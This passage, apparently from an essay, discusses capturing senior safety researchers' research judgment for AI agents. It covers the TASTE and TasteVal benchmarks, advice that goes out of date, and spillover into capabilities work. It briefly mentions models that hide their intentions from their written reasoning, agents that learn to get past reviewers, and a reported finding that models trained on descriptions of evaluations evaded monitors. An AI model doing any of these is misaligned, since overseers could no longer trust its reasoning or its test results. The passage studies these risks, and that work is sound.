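Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on completed projects that are too recent to be in their training data. Experimenters could choose projects whose results surprised senior researchers, as some of the weak-to-strong results surprised Wen's team, and collect advice those researchers had written beforehand. One group of agents would all get the same researcher's advice, agents in a second group would each get a different researcher's, and a third group would get none. If the agents with shared advice missed the surprising results most often, and missed the same ones, that would support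 the objection. If agents tested their advice and dropped it when it failed, Carlsmith's optimism would look more reasonable.

### Advice that depends on current models

Good advice can become bad when the models change. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch because the models write down their intentions or deceive people in obvious ways. A researcher could sensibly tell agents to start by reading a model's written reasoning. If later models stopped revealing their intentions there, an agent following her advice would find nothing suspicious and might conclude that the model was safe.

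Several pieces of advice can also fail at once. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that assumed this was impossible would become unreliable, and so would any advice based on those studies.

Advice about the agents themselves may go out of date even faster. In Jaffe and Sherburn's trend, the leading models' efficiency at designing experiments doubles every three months, which would mean about a fivefold increase between March and October. Guidance written in March on which experiments agents should leave to people could be far too cautious by October.

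Some judgments should last much longer. For example, the invented researcher's objection to instructed lies doesn't depend on which model is lying. Predictions about how techniques and future systems will behave are the judgments most likely to become outdated, and they caused nearly a quarter of the disagreements in TASTE.

The obvious remedy is to record the date and the reason with each piece of advice, and to revise it. An invented entry might read:

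> As of March 2026, models usually write down what they are trying to do, so it makes sense to read a model's written reasoning before calculating anything. One way to check that this is still true is to train a model to cheat on a simple task and count how often its reasoning mentions the cheating. If it does so less than 80% of the time, this advice is no longer reliable.

An agent could run that check on every new model without involving the researcher. Preference labels are much harder to revise because they don't include reasons. If she changed her mind about how models behave, she wouldn't know which of her labels depended on the earlier belief. She would have to judge the proposals again, and engineers would have to retrain any reward model built on the labels. Baig and colleagues kept researchers' comments alongside their scores, which would make revising the labels easier.

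Revising the record also takes time from the same few senior people whose time it was supposed to save. Experimenters could test how often revision is necessary by giving agents the same problems with a two-year-old direction document, its current version, or no document. It would be a reason to revise the document occasionally if the old version helped less than the current one, and a reason not to leave agents with an unmaintained record if they did worse with the old version than with no document.

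### Taste that also speeds up capabilities research

A reader of TASTE complained that it was almost the same as a benchmark for general research taste, which Anthropic could train its models to do well on. Someone who can tell which safety experiments are worth running may also be good at judging which experiments would make a model more powerful.

By Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, doubling a researcher's experimental taste has the same effect as doubling hardware speed. They put their measured trend in taste into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting model. The probability of a runaway in which improvements in taste alone keep speeding up AI progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, and it assumes that taste grows as quickly in large-scale AI development as it does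 on their eight small tasks.

Capabilities researchers may also find recorded taste easier to use than safety researchers do. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that capabilities researchers can ultimately measure success by something objective, such as revenue, and can usually recover from a failure. They could therefore test a senior researcher's advice and keep only what worked, which safety researchers often couldn't do. Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate.

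One of the researchers behind TASTE answered the complaint by combining his distinction between easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify research with one between safety and capabilities. Some invented questions illustrate the four combinations:

| | Easy to verify | Hard to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Which training method gets the most from a weak model's labels? | Would this test catch deception in a much more capable model? |
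| Capabilities | Which mix of training data gives the lowest error for the same computing time? | Which research programme will still be paying off in five years? |

He expects developers to improve models' taste on easy-to-verify questions whatever safety researchers do, because benchmarks for those questions are cheaper to build. TASTE covers hard-to-verify safety questions, and he doubts that gains on one hard-to-verify benchmark carry over well to others, because models would otherwise be much stronger already. He concedes that capabilities research has hard-to-verify questions too, and that a large collection of such benchmarks would help developers find training methods that do carry over. Capabilities researchers could also use the procedure for collecting better labels, but he expects safety researchers to use it more and thinks capabilities researchers would probably have worked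 it out anyway. Baig and colleagues offer the benchmark and the underlying ratings only to AI safety researchers, on request.

His main argument creates a problem for training on recorded judgment. If taste barely carries over between hard-to-verify questions, training on TASTE's labels won't help much with safety problems that its proposals don't cover, but if it carries over easily, it will probably reach capabilities research too. Safety researchers need it to carry over within their field but not beyond it. That is more likely for specific knowledge, such as the ways a lie detector can score well without detecting lies, than for general habits, such as looking for the cheapest experiment that could prove an idea wrong.

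A developer could test this by training one copy of a model on safety researchers' judgments and another on an equal amount of unrelated material. Both copies would then judge new safety proposals and attempt capabilities problems like TasteVal's. The objection would be strong if the first copy improved as much on the capabilities problems as on the proposals. The test would need many more problems than TasteVal's eight, which gave only imprecise estimates.

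### Models that acquire taste anyway

TasteVal also provides the best evidence that recording taste is unnecessary. Jaffe and Sherburn note that laboratories may not yet be training models for experimental taste directly, so the models' improvement could be a by-product of general progress. Attempts by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computing, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. A laboratory might reasonably wait for the next model instead of asking its senior researchers for hundreds of hours of ratings.

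But TasteVal gives the model its problem. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that choosing and defining the problem is the real bottleneck. David Africa, who later reviewed one of the papers by Kirgis and colleagues' agents, divides research into four kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Example | His forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified task | Run a set of tests on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months |
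| Open-ended technical work | Design a new test for sycophancy | Quick progress, with theory perhaps slower than experiments |
| Formalisation | Define deceptive alignment precisely enough to test for it | Perhaps twice as productive with AI, but no major change within 18 months |
| Strategic judgment | Decide what the field should work on | Probably the last to be automated |

Africa bases these forecasts on how easily people can check the work, how well specified it is, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many fields it draws on. Formalisation does badly on most of these. An AI can suggest 20 definitions of a vague concern, but somebody has to recognise the one that captures the original worry. Three of the five research agendas he considered had not yet found the right precise questions. He concludes that choosing research directions well becomes more valuable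 as agents make experiments cheaper to run.

He acknowledged that the evidence was weak. He knew of no good benchmark for formalisation, and his evidence on strategic judgment was mostly that nobody had claimed to automate it. He also thought progress might come suddenly. Better ways of checking claims about alignment could turn formalisation into ordinary technical work, and taste might prove to be a kind of search that people do by intuition. His 18-month period ends in September 2027.

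Later evidence mostly fits his view. In August, 18 of the 19 models tested on TASTE did no better than guessing, and in November Zhong and colleagues still found agents well short of human research communities. TasteVal's three-month doubling describes how quickly models reach a given score, but the quality of their final results, compared with the best expert's, has doubled only about every 15 months. An AI model that classified 540 of the models' final submissions found none with a component new to the literature. But it found none among the human experts' submissions either, so this doesn't show that people are more inventive.

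Africa's view supports hiring more people with good judgment at least as much as it supports recording their judgment. If strategic decisions require someone to combine technical, philosophical and institutional knowledge anew each time, a record of past decisions may leave out most of what made them good.

Even if models acquire taste without help, developers will need a way to tell that they have. Baig and colleagues think the most immediate use for TASTE is to test models that weren't trained on it. The Conceptual Reasoning Index from Cooper and colleagues has a similar purpose for arguments that experiments can't settle. A developer could test how well each new model predicts fresh verdicts from senior researchers, with and without their recorded advice. If the advice no longer improved the model's predictions, and those predictions were as good as another senior researcher's, the advice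 would be unnecessary.

### Reading a record or training on it

Wrong or outdated judgments can mislead an agent whether it reads them in a prompt or learns them in training, so both objections count against every form of record. But the worry that agents will learn to get past reviewers applies when developers train on the reviewers' verdicts, or when one judge picks the best of a very large number of ideas. It doesn't apply to an agent that only reads a critique.

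The capabilities objection applies mainly to training. An operator can show a direction document only to safety agents, but a model trained on the same judgments uses what it learned in every project. Publishing the document reduces this difference, because developers train their models on text from the internet. Researchers may have another reason to keep some records private, since their notes on what evidence would convince them partly describe their tests. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports a finding that models trained on descriptions of how evaluations work went on to evade monitors and look safer on benchmarks.

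Models may acquire taste anyway, which weakens the case for every form of captured judgment, especially those that take the most time to produce. A line in a direction document takes five minutes to write and could be worthwhile even if it is useful for only six months. Two hundred hours of ratings for a reward model would be much harder to justify.
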